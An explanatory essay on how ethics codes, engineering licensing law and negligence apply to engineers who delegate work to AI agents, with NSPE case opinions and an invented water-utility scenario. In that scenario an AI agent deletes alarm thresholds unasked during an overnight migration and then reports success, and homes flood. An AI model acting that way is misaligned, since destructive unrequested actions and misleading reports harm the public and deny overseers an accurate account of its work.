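# Professional Engineering Codes and the Duty of Care When Delegating Work to AI Agents

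## Codes, licences, negligence and AI agents: the background

Three separate sets of rules govern the care that engineers and programmers in the United States must take. Professional societies adopt codes of ethics for their members. State boards license some engineers and can discipline those they license. Negligence law applies to everyone, whether or not they belong to a society or hold a licence, and lets people sue for compensation when someone else's carelessness harms them.

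These rules were developed for work that people did themselves, or did with tools whose output they could check before anyone relied on it. Many engineers and programmers now delegate whole tasks to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, acting on files, software or services without a person approving each step. Delegation means giving an agent a goal and the access to pursue it. If the agent does damage, an ethics committee, a licensing board or a court, depending on the rule, has to decide whether the person who delegated the task took enough care. These bodies have very different powers.

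### Society codes

A professional society's code of ethics applies to people because they joined the society. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, revised its code in 2018 and expected all of its nearly 100,000 members to follow it, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. ACM has no authority over a programmer who never joined, even though its code may describe good practice well.

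Enforcement starts with a complaint, which the procedure in force at ACM in 2022 normally required within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of ACM's ethics committee decides whether to pursue it and, after an inquiry, can recommend penalties ranging from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, including community service and bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM. A member who disputes the recommendation can have a hearing before ACM's governing Council, where three-quarters of all Council members must vote for a penalty, or sometimes before a panel of three. The member has 30 days to appeal, and appeals now go to a separate ACM committee.

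The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose fields include electrical engineering, communications and computing, runs a similar system with a much longer time limit. Anyone may complain about a member within five years of the act, or within five years of discovering it if they could not reasonably have found out sooner. The bylaws of IEEE (2022) provide for four sanctions:

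- censure, which is a letter of reprimand from the board of directors;
- loss of a senior grade of membership;
- suspension;
- expulsion.

A hearing board must find cause by a two-thirds vote, and the directors must confirm it by another two-thirds vote. The directors can reduce the sanction that the board recommends but cannot increase it. IEEE has used these powers. Its *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced a five-year suspension of a senior member for violating the code. Under the same bylaws, IEEE may also support someone whose adherence to the code puts their livelihood at risk, which could matter to an engineer who refuses an order to deploy an AI agent on a system it might damage.

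Neither society can stop an expelled member from writing software or make anyone compensate a victim. ACM's officers can also decline or postpone a complaint when the conduct is already the subject of a lawsuit or government investigation. So ACM may well act last, or not at all, in the cases where the harm is worst.

### Licensing rules

A licensed engineer, called a Professional Engineer in the United States, practises with the permission of a public board that can also discipline them. The engineer takes responsibility for a document by sealing it with a stamp and signature, and must first have had "responsible charge" of the work, which roughly means direction and control over it.

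Each state has its own statute, and the grounds for discipline can be broad. The West Virginia Legislature's *§30-13-21. Disciplinary action* allows the board to discipline an engineer who has "been negligent, incompetent or committed an act of misconduct" in practice, and that wording does not require that anyone was hurt. The board can reprimand the engineer, impose probation or a civil penalty, or suspend or revoke the registration.

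The fines are small: North Carolina's statute, as published by FindLaw, caps the civil penalty for an engineer at $5,000. Losing the licence is the serious threat, since it takes away the right to practise. North Carolina's board may also revoke a firm's authorisation if an officer or director has done something that would be grounds for revoking an individual's licence.

Penalty guidelines for engineers in a notice from the Florida Administrative Register list "improper delegation of professional responsibilities" as a ground for discipline. The penalties range from a $1,000 fine per count and a year's probation to licence revocation. The phrase alone does not settle whether giving a task to software, such as an AI agent, counts as delegation in this sense.

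Disciplinary cases often concern routine matters. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* lists a $1,000 fine for an engineer who signed and sealed work with a lapsed licence, and several orders against engineers who had not met continuing training requirements.

Most American programmers hold no engineering licence, so a licensing board has no licence to revoke. Some licensing law still applies to unlicensed people. The Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Surveyors' *Section 475.19. Allegations of violations* appears alongside a section that sets criminal penalties for practising engineering without a licence. That section also covers some uses of the word "engineer" by unlicensed people.

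### Negligence

A tort is a wrongful act or omission for which the injured person can sue. In the United States tort law is mostly state law, and judges built up much of it case by case. Negligence is the tort of carelessness. Following the outline in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the person who sues (the plaintiff) must ordinarily prove four things about the person they are suing (the defendant):

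- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff an obligation to take care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than the duty required.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two was direct and foreseeable enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a kind of harm that the law recognises, such as bodily injury or damage to property.

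Canadian courts generally use the same four elements. According to UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, however, courts have listed anywhere from two to five, and some scholars prefer five because "causation" covers two ideas, the factual link and its legal sufficiency.

The level of care required depends on who the defendant is. A motorist owes pedestrians and other drivers reasonable care, while a doctor must meet the stricter standard that prevails in medicine. Courts sometimes decide whether a defendant should have taken a precaution by weighing its burden against the harm it could be expected to prevent, a comparison called the Hand formula.

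Carelessness alone does not give anyone a negligence claim. VCU Libraries' *Negligence Torts*, a chapter of a university textbook, gives the example of a painter whose bucket lands on a homeowner's car. The homeowner can recover the cost of the damage, but would have no case if the bucket had landed on the painter's own car, even though the painter would have been just as careless. Courts are also less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, than claims for injury or damaged property.

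Courts enforce the law of negligence only when somebody sues. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, which are meant to return the plaintiff to their position before the harm. A defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage may have to pay the owner $3,000. A court can add punitive damages for particularly egregious conduct. Unlike a North Carolina fine, compensation grows with the harm, although some statutes cap it. After a serious accident, it can be far larger than any fine a licensing board would impose.

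### How an agent differs from earlier tools

Engineers have long relied on machines. The useful way to distinguish an AI agent from earlier machines is by what a person sees before the machine's work takes effect.

Calculators, design programs and chatbots all let a person check the output before it has any effect. An engineer who works out a load on a calculator sees the number before using it. A design program does far more at once, including calculations that nobody will redo by hand, but it still produces a drawing or a table that an engineer can examine before a contractor pours any concrete. A programmer who asks a chatbot for a command to reorganise a database sees the command on the screen and then has to run it. People may still check these outputs badly or not at all.

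With an agent, there may be no point at which a person checks the work before it takes effect. The person writes a goal and grants access. The agent breaks the goal into steps and uses the result of each to choose the next, until it finishes or gets stuck. The person has seen only their own instruction before the changes are made, and the report that usually follows is written by the agent itself. An approval gate restores the checking point by making the agent stop until a person or an independent check lets it continue. The set-up therefore matters as much as the underlying model, because the same model can be a chatbot in one set-up and an agent in another that gives it access to a live system.

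Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume, and that negligence and product liability can deal with the harm they cause after some targeted adjustments. This seems persuasive for the companies that build agents, because they design and test them much as other manufacturers do their products. It fits the people who use agents less well. Someone operating a power saw is there when it cuts, but someone who delegates a job to an agent may not be watching when it acts. Herbosch accepts that, as AI advances, the law may need to look more at the agent's own behaviour and less at the people around it.

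Delegation is now ordinary in software work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported in *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) that 66% of AI users said they worked with coding agents. They mostly had AI write code in areas they already knew (67%) and find bugs (61%). Only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot the live systems that customers depend on. Respondents chose to take part, so the exact percentages may be off, but the gap between writing code and running live systems is wide. Outside software, the same kind of agent can work on an engineer's files, for instance by changing the pipe sizes in a hydraulic model, rerunning it and updating the drawings.

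The fuller results from Stack Overflow (2026) suggest why people hold back. Of the roughly 14,300 people who answered a question about trust, 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and about 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. The company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, has said that with AI "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents", but managers often cannot easily verify the work their staff did overnight.

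### The water-utility example

An invented case shows how the rules apply. A software engineer at a water utility has to move the utility's alarm database to a new server. The database holds a threshold for each pumping station. When the water rises above that level, an alarm sounds in the control room and a crew goes out. The engineer's manager has approved using an AI agent for the job. Late one afternoon, the engineer tells the agent to migrate the database, gives it full access to the old and new systems, doesn't require it to stop for approval at any point, and goes home.

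During the night the agent deletes the alarm thresholds, completes the rest of the migration and reports success. A few hours later a pump fails at one of the stations. The water rises, but no alarm sounds, so nobody comes. By morning the neighbouring homes have flooded.

The care of four parties is in question:

- The engineer chose to delegate this task, decided how much access to give, and left the agent to run unwatched.
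- The manager approved the agent for work on a safety system and was responsible for whatever instructions the engineer had, or lacked, about using it.
- The utility employed them both, ran the pumps, and could have arranged a second alarm that did not depend on the database. As their employer it may also have to pay for their negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself.
- The agent's developer built and tested it, chose how it handles deletions by default, and decided what to tell customers about its limits.

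Some reformers have proposed legal personhood for AI systems, but at present an AI agent cannot be sued, so a homeowner with water damage has to sue a person or an organisation.

ACM or IEEE could discipline the engineer or the manager only if they were members, and a state board could revoke a licence only if one of them held one. The neighbours could bring a negligence claim against any of the four. Damage would be easy to prove, since their homes were flooded. A nearby shop that stayed dry but lost a week's sales would have a harder time. Causation would be harder to prove because the pump would have failed anyway, so the neighbours would have to show that a working alarm would have brought a crew in time to prevent the flood.

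If a colleague had instead noticed the missing thresholds at dawn, while the pumps were still running, the engineer's conduct would have been the same. The neighbours would have had no claim because they suffered no harm. An ethics committee could still have investigated the engineer's conduct, and so could a board with West Virginia's powers if the engineer was licensed.

Most of the argument would be about breach. Herbosch notes that it can be hard to tell whether harm came from careless development or use, or from the ordinary imperfection of a system that performs well overall. In Herbosch's view, developers are generally best placed to reduce the risks, but users should be held responsible for harm when they understood the danger and went ahead. Users' accountability should also grow with their ability to make an informed choice about deployment. On this approach, the engineer's liability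 would depend a good deal on what the developer had disclosed about unprompted deletions and what the engineer had already seen the agent do to other databases.

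## What the ACM and IEEE codes ask of people who rely on automated tools

An ethics committee looking into the engineer at the water utility would not start from the four elements of negligence. It would compare what the engineer did with a written code. Three codes bear on this kind of work, and all of them are older than the everyday use of AI agents:

- The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which ACM (2018) adopted in June of that year, has 25 principles, each with a paragraph or more of guidance.
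- The IEEE Code of Ethics is a list of ten short commitments. The current text from IEEE includes revisions up to June 2020.
- The Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice has eighty numbered clauses. ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE's branch for computing, both adopted it. Communications of the ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved* printed the final version, 5.2, with a 1998 copyright, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics* page still carries it.

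Neither ACM nor IEEE appears to be revising its code. IEEE's rules require it to publish any proposed change at least three months before its directors take a final vote. In Britain, the Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code in April 2026, citing the rise of AI as one reason (ICE, 2026).

### The ACM Code

ACM's principles all complete the sentence "A computing professional should...". *ACM Code of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that the drafters chose "should" because principles can conflict, and a person who "must" follow two conflicting principles will break the Code whatever they do. The third draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. The adopted text also uses "must" for two duties that matter to anyone relying on automated tools. Professionals must tell the employer or client if they find they lack an expertise the work needs, and they must report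 any issue that might lead to major risk.

Principle 1.2 of the ACM code, on avoiding harm, defines harm broadly. It includes the unjustified destruction of information as well as unjustified injury and damage to property, so an agent that wipes a table of data may have done harm in ACM's sense even if it causes no physical damage. The people responsible for unintended harm must undo or reduce it as far as they can, even if they were only carrying out an assigned duty. They should also report signs of risk, and may have to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing, but only after looking into the matter carefully, because a misguided report can also do harm.

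Under the same principle, professionals should follow generally accepted best practice unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. This offers limited guidance on using agents on live systems, because Stack Overflow's survey suggests that few programmers use AI there, which leaves few peers to copy. Older practices still apply, such as backing up a database before changing it.

Under principle 1.3 of the ACM code, a professional should fully disclose a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems to "the appropriate parties". The drafters added this language partly to cover technologies that are opaque even to their developers. The principle most obviously applies to what developers tell customers, but users may also know things that should be disclosed. If an engineer has seen an agent delete data without being told to, the manager who is about to approve that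 agent is surely an appropriate party.

Two principles in the ACM code deal with competence. Under Principle 2.2, competence covers technical knowledge and an awareness of the social setting in which the work will operate, and professionals should keep it up to date. Under Principle 2.6, a professional should judge whether an assignment is feasible and advisable, and whether they have the skills for it, before accepting it. If they lack a skill, the employer can give them time to learn, find someone else or drop the job, but the code does not list going ahead with an unqualified person as an option.

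Principle 2.4 calls for professional review at all stages. Where appropriate, professionals should seek review from peers and from stakeholders, the people the system affects. At the water utility, stakeholders would include the control-room staff who wait for the alarms.

Principle 2.5 of the ACM code is the most relevant to AI agents. It requires thorough evaluation of computer systems and their risks, and "extraordinary care" in identifying and reducing the risks of machine-learning systems. If a system's future risks cannot be reliably predicted, they must be reassessed frequently as the system evolves in use, or the system "should not be deployed". According to Communications of the ACM, the drafters meant this guidance to help with the release of self-modifying systems. An agent that does not modify itself can raise the same problem, because its developer can replace the underlying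 model between jobs and because its behaviour depends on the contents of the files it opens.

Principle 3.7 covers systems that have become part of society's infrastructure. It is a leadership principle, but ACM defines a leader loosely, as anyone in a group with influence or with educational or managerial responsibilities. Leaders should be good stewards of these systems and monitor how much society depends on them. The guidance ends with its most demanding requirement, which is that computing professionals have a duty to see that a suitable standard of care is developed if none exists. Few organisations have a settled standard for supervising AI agents, so on a plain reading this duty already applies.

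### The IEEE and Software Engineering codes

IEEE's code is far shorter and has no guidance attached. Members agree to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. They also agree to welcome and offer honest criticism of technical work, to admit and correct their mistakes, and to keep their claims and estimates realistic.

IEEE members also agree to take on technological tasks for others only if training or experience qualifies them, "or after full disclosure of pertinent limitations". This rule is looser than ACM's. An IEEE member who tells a client "I've never supervised one of these agents on a live system" has met the condition and can proceed if the client agrees.

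The IEEE code mentions AI only in a commitment to improve people's understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems". That commitment is about explaining AI to society and gives no instruction on using it. The clause on avoiding injury to others covers only false or malicious actions, rumours and abuse, so ordinary carelessness would have to fall under public safety.

The Software Engineering Code is the oldest of the three and, oddly, the easiest to apply to agents, because many of its clauses concern the moment when a person accepts a piece of work. The relevant ones in Communications of the ACM are these:

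- Clause 1.03: approve software only with a "well-founded belief" that it is safe, meets its specification and passes appropriate tests.
- Clause 2.04: make sure that an authorised person has approved any document you rely on, where it needs approval.
- Clause 3.10: ensure adequate testing, debugging and review.
- Clause 3.14: maintain the integrity of data.
- Clause 3.15: treat maintenance as professionally as new development.
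- Clause 4.02: endorse a document only if you agree with it and either supervised its preparation or are competent in its subject.
- Clause 6.08: take responsibility for detecting, correcting and reporting errors.

The phrase "as appropriate" qualifies nearly all of these, but "well-founded belief" is still a useful test. The usual evidence that an agent has finished a job properly is its own report, and a belief based only on that report does not seem well founded. The engineer needs other evidence, but does not necessarily have to read every line the agent wrote, since a good set of tests could support the belief as well as reading does, or better.

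Clause 4.02 is harder to apply to agents, because in 1998 "supervision" meant overseeing people. Someone who sets an agent a goal, watches it work and corrects it might fairly claim to have supervised it, but the claim is much weaker if they left it to run unattended. In both cases the clause also requires them to agree with the document, which is difficult without reading it.

### Applying the codes to someone who delegates

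Most of these clauses describe a person who designs, tests, evaluates or approves a system. Someone who delegates a task to an agent did not build the agent and may never have thought of themselves as evaluating it. The ACM Code still covers them, since its preamble extends to "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", but much of what it requires of them has to be inferred.

An engineer's duties under the codes depend on whether an agent's changes count as the engineer's own work. If they do, clause 1.01 of the Software Engineering Code makes the engineer fully responsible for them, and ACM's principle 2.4 suggests that a colleague should review them too. If they count as someone else's work, the engineer is the reviewer, and clause 7.04 of the Software Engineering Code requires a candid, documented review. It seems better to treat the changes as the engineer's own work,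 because an agent cannot join a society or accept responsibility. Treating them as someone else's would leave the work with no author to whom any code applies, and would let the engineer's own glance at the output count as peer review.

It seems right to read "deployed" in ACM's principle 2.5 as covering both a developer that releases an agent and a utility that connects the agent to its alarm database. The utility is also deploying the agent in the ordinary sense of the word, and it knows things the developer does not, such as what will flood if the alarms fail.

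Frequent reassessment makes sense for a system that runs for years, but an agent doing an overnight migration will have finished before anyone reassesses the risk in the morning. For a single job that is hard to reverse, the reassessment would have to happen while the agent is working, for instance at an approval gate before it deletes anything. If nobody can arrange that, and the risks are unpredictable, the principle suggests not using the agent for that job.

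The codes also leave open what competence requires when an engineer delegates work to an agent. They do not separate knowledge of the work from knowledge of the tool, because with older tools the person doing the work needed both. An engineer may know databases thoroughly but not know how a particular agent behaves when it meets a table it cannot convert. Another may understand the agent well but use it for a job they could never have done by hand. It is hard to see how someone could meet the duties to test and review without some of each kind of knowledge. The second engineer is probably in the worse position, since they would not recognise a wrong result.

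None of the three codes specifies how many changes to inspect, how much access to grant or how long an agent may run unattended.

### The water-utility engineer under the codes

Suppose the engineer in the example belongs to both societies. The best points in the engineer's favour are that the manager had assigned the job and approved the agent, and that nothing suggests the engineer was unqualified to migrate a database. It also helps if the engineer followed any policy the utility had on agents, because ACM's principle 2.3 requires members to respect their employer's rules.

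The case against them is mostly about evaluation and testing. They gave an unsupervised machine-learning system full access to a database on which public safety depended. Nobody checked that each pumping station still had a threshold before the control room relied on the new server. Such a check is basic testing under clause 3.10 and basic care for data under clause 3.14, and it would have exposed the problem whether a person or an agent had made the mistake. ACM's principle 2.5 strengthens the case because the tool was AI, but a committee could probably reach the same result without that principle.

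The manager's position may be worse. The ACM code gives leaders extra duties towards infrastructure, and principle 3.4 condemns processes that negligently violate the Code or tend to enable others to violate it. Approving an agent for an alarm system with no rules for its use looks like such a process. The lack of an industry standard would not fully excuse the manager, because leaders have a duty under principle 3.7 to see that one is developed. The engineer could cite clause 5.02 of the Software Engineering Code, under which managers should make sure that engineers know about a standard before anyone holds them to it.

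For staff at the agent's developer, the main issue would be disclosure. If they knew that the agent sometimes deleted data unprompted and the product's documentation didn't mention it, ACM principle 1.3 is the obvious one to consider first.

The codes go further than negligence law in the version of the story where a colleague spots the missing thresholds at dawn. Suppose the engineer restores them from a backup, tells nobody, and no pump fails. The neighbours have no claim. But reporting an issue that might have led to major risk is one of the few things an ACM member "must" do, and the engineer has not done it. IEEE's commitments to acknowledge errors and disclose dangers promptly also favour reporting it. This matters especially for agents, because the next user can't learn from a near miss that nobody reports.

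### ACM's policy papers on AI

ACM has dealt with agents more directly in its policy work. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) reports that ACM's US technology policy committee responded to the growing abilities of agentic AI in 2025 by stressing clear responsibility, strong monitoring and transparent governance. Monitoring is the useful addition to the Code. The Code's duties of review and evaluation could all be met before and after a job, whereas monitoring means that somebody, or something independent of the agent, is watching during it. The article also argues that "vibe coding", in which developers produce and fix code by going back and forth with a language model, effectively hands significant design decisions to AI agents. Many programmers may therefore be delegating work without calling it that.

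ACM's Technology Policy Council also publishes short technical bulletins called TechBriefs, including one on AI-assisted programming in April 2026 and one on agentic AI in June. According to ACM, the series exists primarily "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies". TechBriefs are not part of the Code, so ignoring one is not in itself a violation. They could still matter indirectly, because Principle 1.2 refers to generally accepted best practice without defining it, and an ethics committee deciding what that means for agents might well consult ACM's bulletins.

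### Whether codes change what people do

Codes of ethics are often criticised as too vague to guide anyone. When drafters consulted on the ACM Code, some respondents called phrases such as "the public good" so vague as to be meaningless. Critics also say that codes make no difference to behaviour, and an experiment has tested this with the ACM Code.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. All imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers chose about half at random (29 students and 49 professionals), told them that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, showed them a short version and linked to the full one. They told the others only that the company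 had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas, on matters such as code quality, user data and the duty to report problems, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The Code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the eleven dilemmas. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that a good code was still "an admirable thing for ACM to do", but that the profession now had to ask what else would promote ethical behaviour. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a critical review of AI guidelines, calls the results "disillusioning" and adds that engineers get little systematic ethics education and have little power within their organisations to raise concerns.

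This is decent evidence that showing people a code just before they decide does not do much. It is weaker evidence that codes are useless, for several reasons:

- The comparison group had also heard that their employer cared about ethics. The experiment therefore compared the Code with a general ethical reminder, and could not show how either compares with no reminder at all.
- The samples were small. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the Code (71%) picked the first option, against 28 of 56 (50%) in the comparison group. Even that gap did not count as significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. Moderate effects could easily have gone unnoticed.
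- Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. When the choice was between taking code home on a personal drive and staying late at work, 32 of the 34 students who had not seen the Code already chose to stay.
- Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do under a deadline.

Of the earlier studies in other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, several found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and others found no effect. They also cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington, which found that codes did little to keep information-systems employees from misusing computers, while denial of responsibility had a larger effect. That finding is worrying for work delegated to agents, because "the agent did it" is an easy denial. However, the link is speculative, because nobody in the 2018 experiment faced a dilemma about delegating to an AI.

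One result did suggest that knowing about a real case can help. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and none of them said they would build similar software. Students who did not mention it were more willing. The study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, so those who recognised it may have differed in other ways. Still, it would be easy to test whether a well-told account of an agent wrecking a live system encourages careful supervision more than principle 2.5 does.

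The preamble answers the charge of vagueness by stating that the Code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", a point that Donald Gotterbarn, who co-chaired ACM's ethics committee, repeated when ACM announced the update. The Code is meant as a basis for judgement when principles conflict. Communications of the ACM also carried its drafters' defence of the breadth of "the public good" as a practical choice for a worldwide membership. The Code avoids naming particular technologies so that it can apply to new ones. This has worked fairly well, since principle 2.5 reads more naturally now that AI agents are in use than it did in 2018.

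This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge of ineffectiveness, since a code that serves as a basis for decisions ought to change some of them. But a code can also be useful in ways that the experiment did not test. The Software Engineering Code bars managers from asking engineers to act against it (5.11) and from punishing anyone who voices ethical concerns about a project (5.12). An engineer who thinks an agent should not touch the alarm database can cite a published rule instead of a private worry. A code may also be used in court as evidence of what the profession expects. "Extraordinary care", though, gives people very little guidance on how much checking an agent needs.

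### Enforcement against a careless delegator

Vague wording also makes punishment harder. Under the procedure ACM had in force in 2022, a complaint should identify the provision the member allegedly violated. If the case reaches a hearing, ACM's Council has to decide whether a violation more likely than not occurred, and then whether it shows a lack of integrity or gives some other reasonable cause for action. Fabricating test results would easily count as a lack of integrity. An engineer who trusted an agent too much has shown poor judgement, but not obviously a lack of integrity, so the complaint would probably depend on "other reasonable cause".

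Expulsion was the only penalty in the 1992 Code, but its successor allows for degrees of violation by design. A member who delegates carelessly for the first time seems more likely to receive counselling or a letter of admonishment than to be expelled. ACM can also offer a remedy early and close the matter confidentially if the member accepts.

Time limits on complaints could also be a problem, because an agent's mistake may stay hidden for months. If the pump had failed a year after the migration, ACM's usual 180-day limit, which runs from the violation, would have passed before anyone knew the thresholds were missing. A complaint could then proceed only at the discretion of the ethics committee's chair. IEEE's five-year limit suits this kind of error much better. IEEE also has an anonymous 24-hour reporting line, run by an outside company, which may help a junior engineer who is uneasy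 about what a manager has let an agent do.

Most ACM disciplinary proceedings are confidential. ACM may announce to its members that the Council has found action appropriate, but it keeps the hearing record private unless it must disclose it to carry out the penalty or meet a legal obligation. If ACM disciplined ten members for careless use of agents, the rest of the profession might never learn what they had done wrong. Courts, by contrast, publish their reasons, so later courts and lawyers can learn what reasonable care meant in a given case.

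## Responsible charge: when a licensed engineer may seal work a machine produced

The ACM and IEEE codes do not specify how closely someone must follow work they have delegated. Licensing law partly settles this for engineers by allowing them to seal only work over which they had responsible charge.

The hydraulic model is a better example here than the water utility's alarm database, because moving the database would probably not produce a document that needs a seal. Suppose a licensed engineer asks an agent one evening to resize the pipes in a model of a town's water supply, rerun the model and update the drawings. The next morning the engineer reads the finished drawings, finds nothing wrong and wants to seal them.

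### What responsible charge means

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership society, issued its position statement *Responsible Charge* in January 2017 and revised it in September 2019. Under it, responsible charge means taking an active part in the engineering from the first idea to the finished work. The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally or supervise and control the others who make them. An engineer who was not involved in the design and only reviews the drawings after they are prepared has not been in responsible charge.

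The statement builds on a shorter definition, "direct control and personal supervision", from the model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). NCEES's members are the licensing boards, and its model law is a template with no legal force until a state adopts it.

North Carolina has a detailed rule that does bind. Its licensing board amended rule 56.0701(d) with effect from May 2024, and the board's lawyer, Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explained the change. An engineer who seals a document must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and must also:

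- have and use the authority to review, change, reject or approve the work, both when it is finished and "throughout the development of the work";
- know personally what the work covers, what it needs and where its limits are;
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show a grasp of the work;
- accept full responsibility for it.

The engineer also has the burden of proving all this, and must keep calculations, drawings and other records to do so. An engineer who was careful could therefore still lose a disciplinary case if they cannot show what happened between the instruction to an agent and the finished drawing.

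The amendment lets engineers in North Carolina have responsible charge over subcontractors as well as their own employees. Tripp says that the key components otherwise stay the same, and reprints ten questions that a former board member, Stacey Smith, wrote as a test. An engineer who uses an agent can easily say yes to a few of them, such as whether they set the criteria and whether they can require changes. How they set the agent up determines whether they were involved from start to finish and spent enough time during the work to understand its details. The awkward questions are whether they know the capabilities and methods of the individual doing the work, and whether they trained that individual.

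The engineer with the resized pipes would have trouble meeting this rule because they had no part in the work while it was going on. This is true even though they know what the town needs, accept responsibility, and might be able to answer any question about the new sizes after a morning's study.

A real case suggests that a board may require engineers to have prepared or supervised the work they seal, even when that work is sound. Savino and Smith (2005) describe an engineer whose client asked him to review another firm's plans and seal them if he approved. He checked all the calculations, found them accurate and sealed the plans. His state board still found a violation, because he had neither prepared the plans nor supervised their preparation. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) considered the same facts and found no breach of its own code, which allowed members to seal plans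 they had reviewed.

The reason for the board's position is that a finished drawing, whether a person or an agent produced it, shows what the designer chose but not which options they rejected or what they assumed about the site. An engineer who checks the calculations can confirm that the numbers follow from the assumptions and still miss a wrong assumption.

### NSPE's opinions on computer-aided design

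NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on short sets of facts, usually about an unnamed "Engineer A". It can't revoke licences, but it has been considering machine-assisted design since 1990.

NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6) considered two engineers who had sealed documents produced with computer-assisted drafting and design. One had prepared the documents himself, and the other had sealed the work of people under his direction and control. The ethics board found both practices ethical, provided the engineer had checked and reviewed the plans "in some detail". The board already named AI as the next development, and it warned that past success with a system might lead engineers to adopt a solution they had neither prepared nor fully understood.

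The ethics board had to soften an earlier opinion, Case 86-2, to reach this result. In that case, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that his staff had prepared. He had helped set the concept and the design requirements and had answered technical questions, but he had too many projects to check any design in detail, and he trusted the people he had hired. The board called this unethical, reading the code so literally that an engineer would have had to perform every task behind a drawing in order to seal it. Many engineers objected that this did not match normal practice. In Case 90-6, the board agreed that a code should not impose an impossible standard and said the chief engineer could have sealed his staff's plans if he had reviewed them in some detail.

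The chief engineer is a good comparison for someone who runs a dozen agents at once. He was involved from the start but never looked closely at the results, so he would fail even the softened test. The engineer in the ASCE case looked closely at the results but was not involved in the design, and he also failed. An engineer who wants to be safe needs to be involved in the design and to review the results closely. NSPE acknowledged in a later opinion that its position statement on responsible charge "goes further".

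Case 90-6 also shows that the standard can change when practice changes. If most engineers come to seal agents' drawings after a single read-through, some will argue that the rule has become unrealistic. That argument would be weak unless the practice had proved safe.

NSPE's *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, Case 98-3, is about competence. A chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities ordered a CD-ROM advertised as letting him design any construction project, including highways, by pointing and clicking. He then began to offer design services. The ethics board found this unethical and compared it to getting a certificate from a diploma mill, since the engineer had in effect certified his own competence by buying the CD-ROM.

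The disc in Case 98-3 was presumably not very good, whereas a current AI agent might well produce a decent highway design. The reasoning in the case still seems to apply, since an engineer who could not have designed the highway would have trouble spotting a faulty design.

### Case 24-2: an AI-drafted report and AI-drafted plans

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-2, is the ethics board's main opinion on AI. Client W hired Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a chemical contaminant and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to a site's groundwater infrastructure. The report was to include an analysis of groundwater data from the site, which Engineer A had been observing for over a year. Engineer A was better at engineering than at writing, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had just retired.

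Engineer A used AI for both the report and the plans without telling the client. For the report, Engineer A gave the software the client's information and refined the prompts a few times to get a first draft. Engineer A then checked the key facts against professional journals, searched to make sure the wording did not match existing text, and made small edits. For the plans, Engineer A used a drafting tool that was new to the market and that Engineer A had never used before. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site.

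The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The ethics board considered three questions:

- Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check? Partly. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had not asked the client's permission to disclose private information and had not included the technical citations the report needed.
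- Was it ethical to use AI for the plans, given the high-level review? Using the tool was not unethical in itself. It was unethical to seal the plans and hand them over without having kept responsible charge over the tool and its output.
- Did Engineer A have to tell the client about the AI? No, unless the contract required it. Engineers should nevertheless consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role.

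The criticism of the report was unrelated to how well Engineer A had checked it. The ethics board's privacy concern was that putting the client's information into an "open-source interface" was much the same as placing it in the public domain. This is too broad, because an engineer can run open-source software on their own computer without sending data anywhere. The board's reasoning is stronger for an online service that keeps what users type.

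The ethics board held that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control because of the thorough review, cross-checking and edits. The plans did not meet that standard because the review was too shallow to catch errors that the client then found. By the board's account, the two differed mostly in how well they were checked.

That account is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, which the opinion quotes. If review after preparation is not enough, a thorough review should not have been enough for the report either. The better explanation is probably that Engineer A had done much of the engineering behind the report, having watched the site for a year and collected the material. The client's comments also suggest that Engineer A wrote the groundwater analysis, since that section needed grammar edits while the introduction was unusually polished. The AI supplied prose about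 a known chemical that a reader can check against the literature. For the plans, however, the AI chose the basic layouts and technical specifications, which are engineering decisions.

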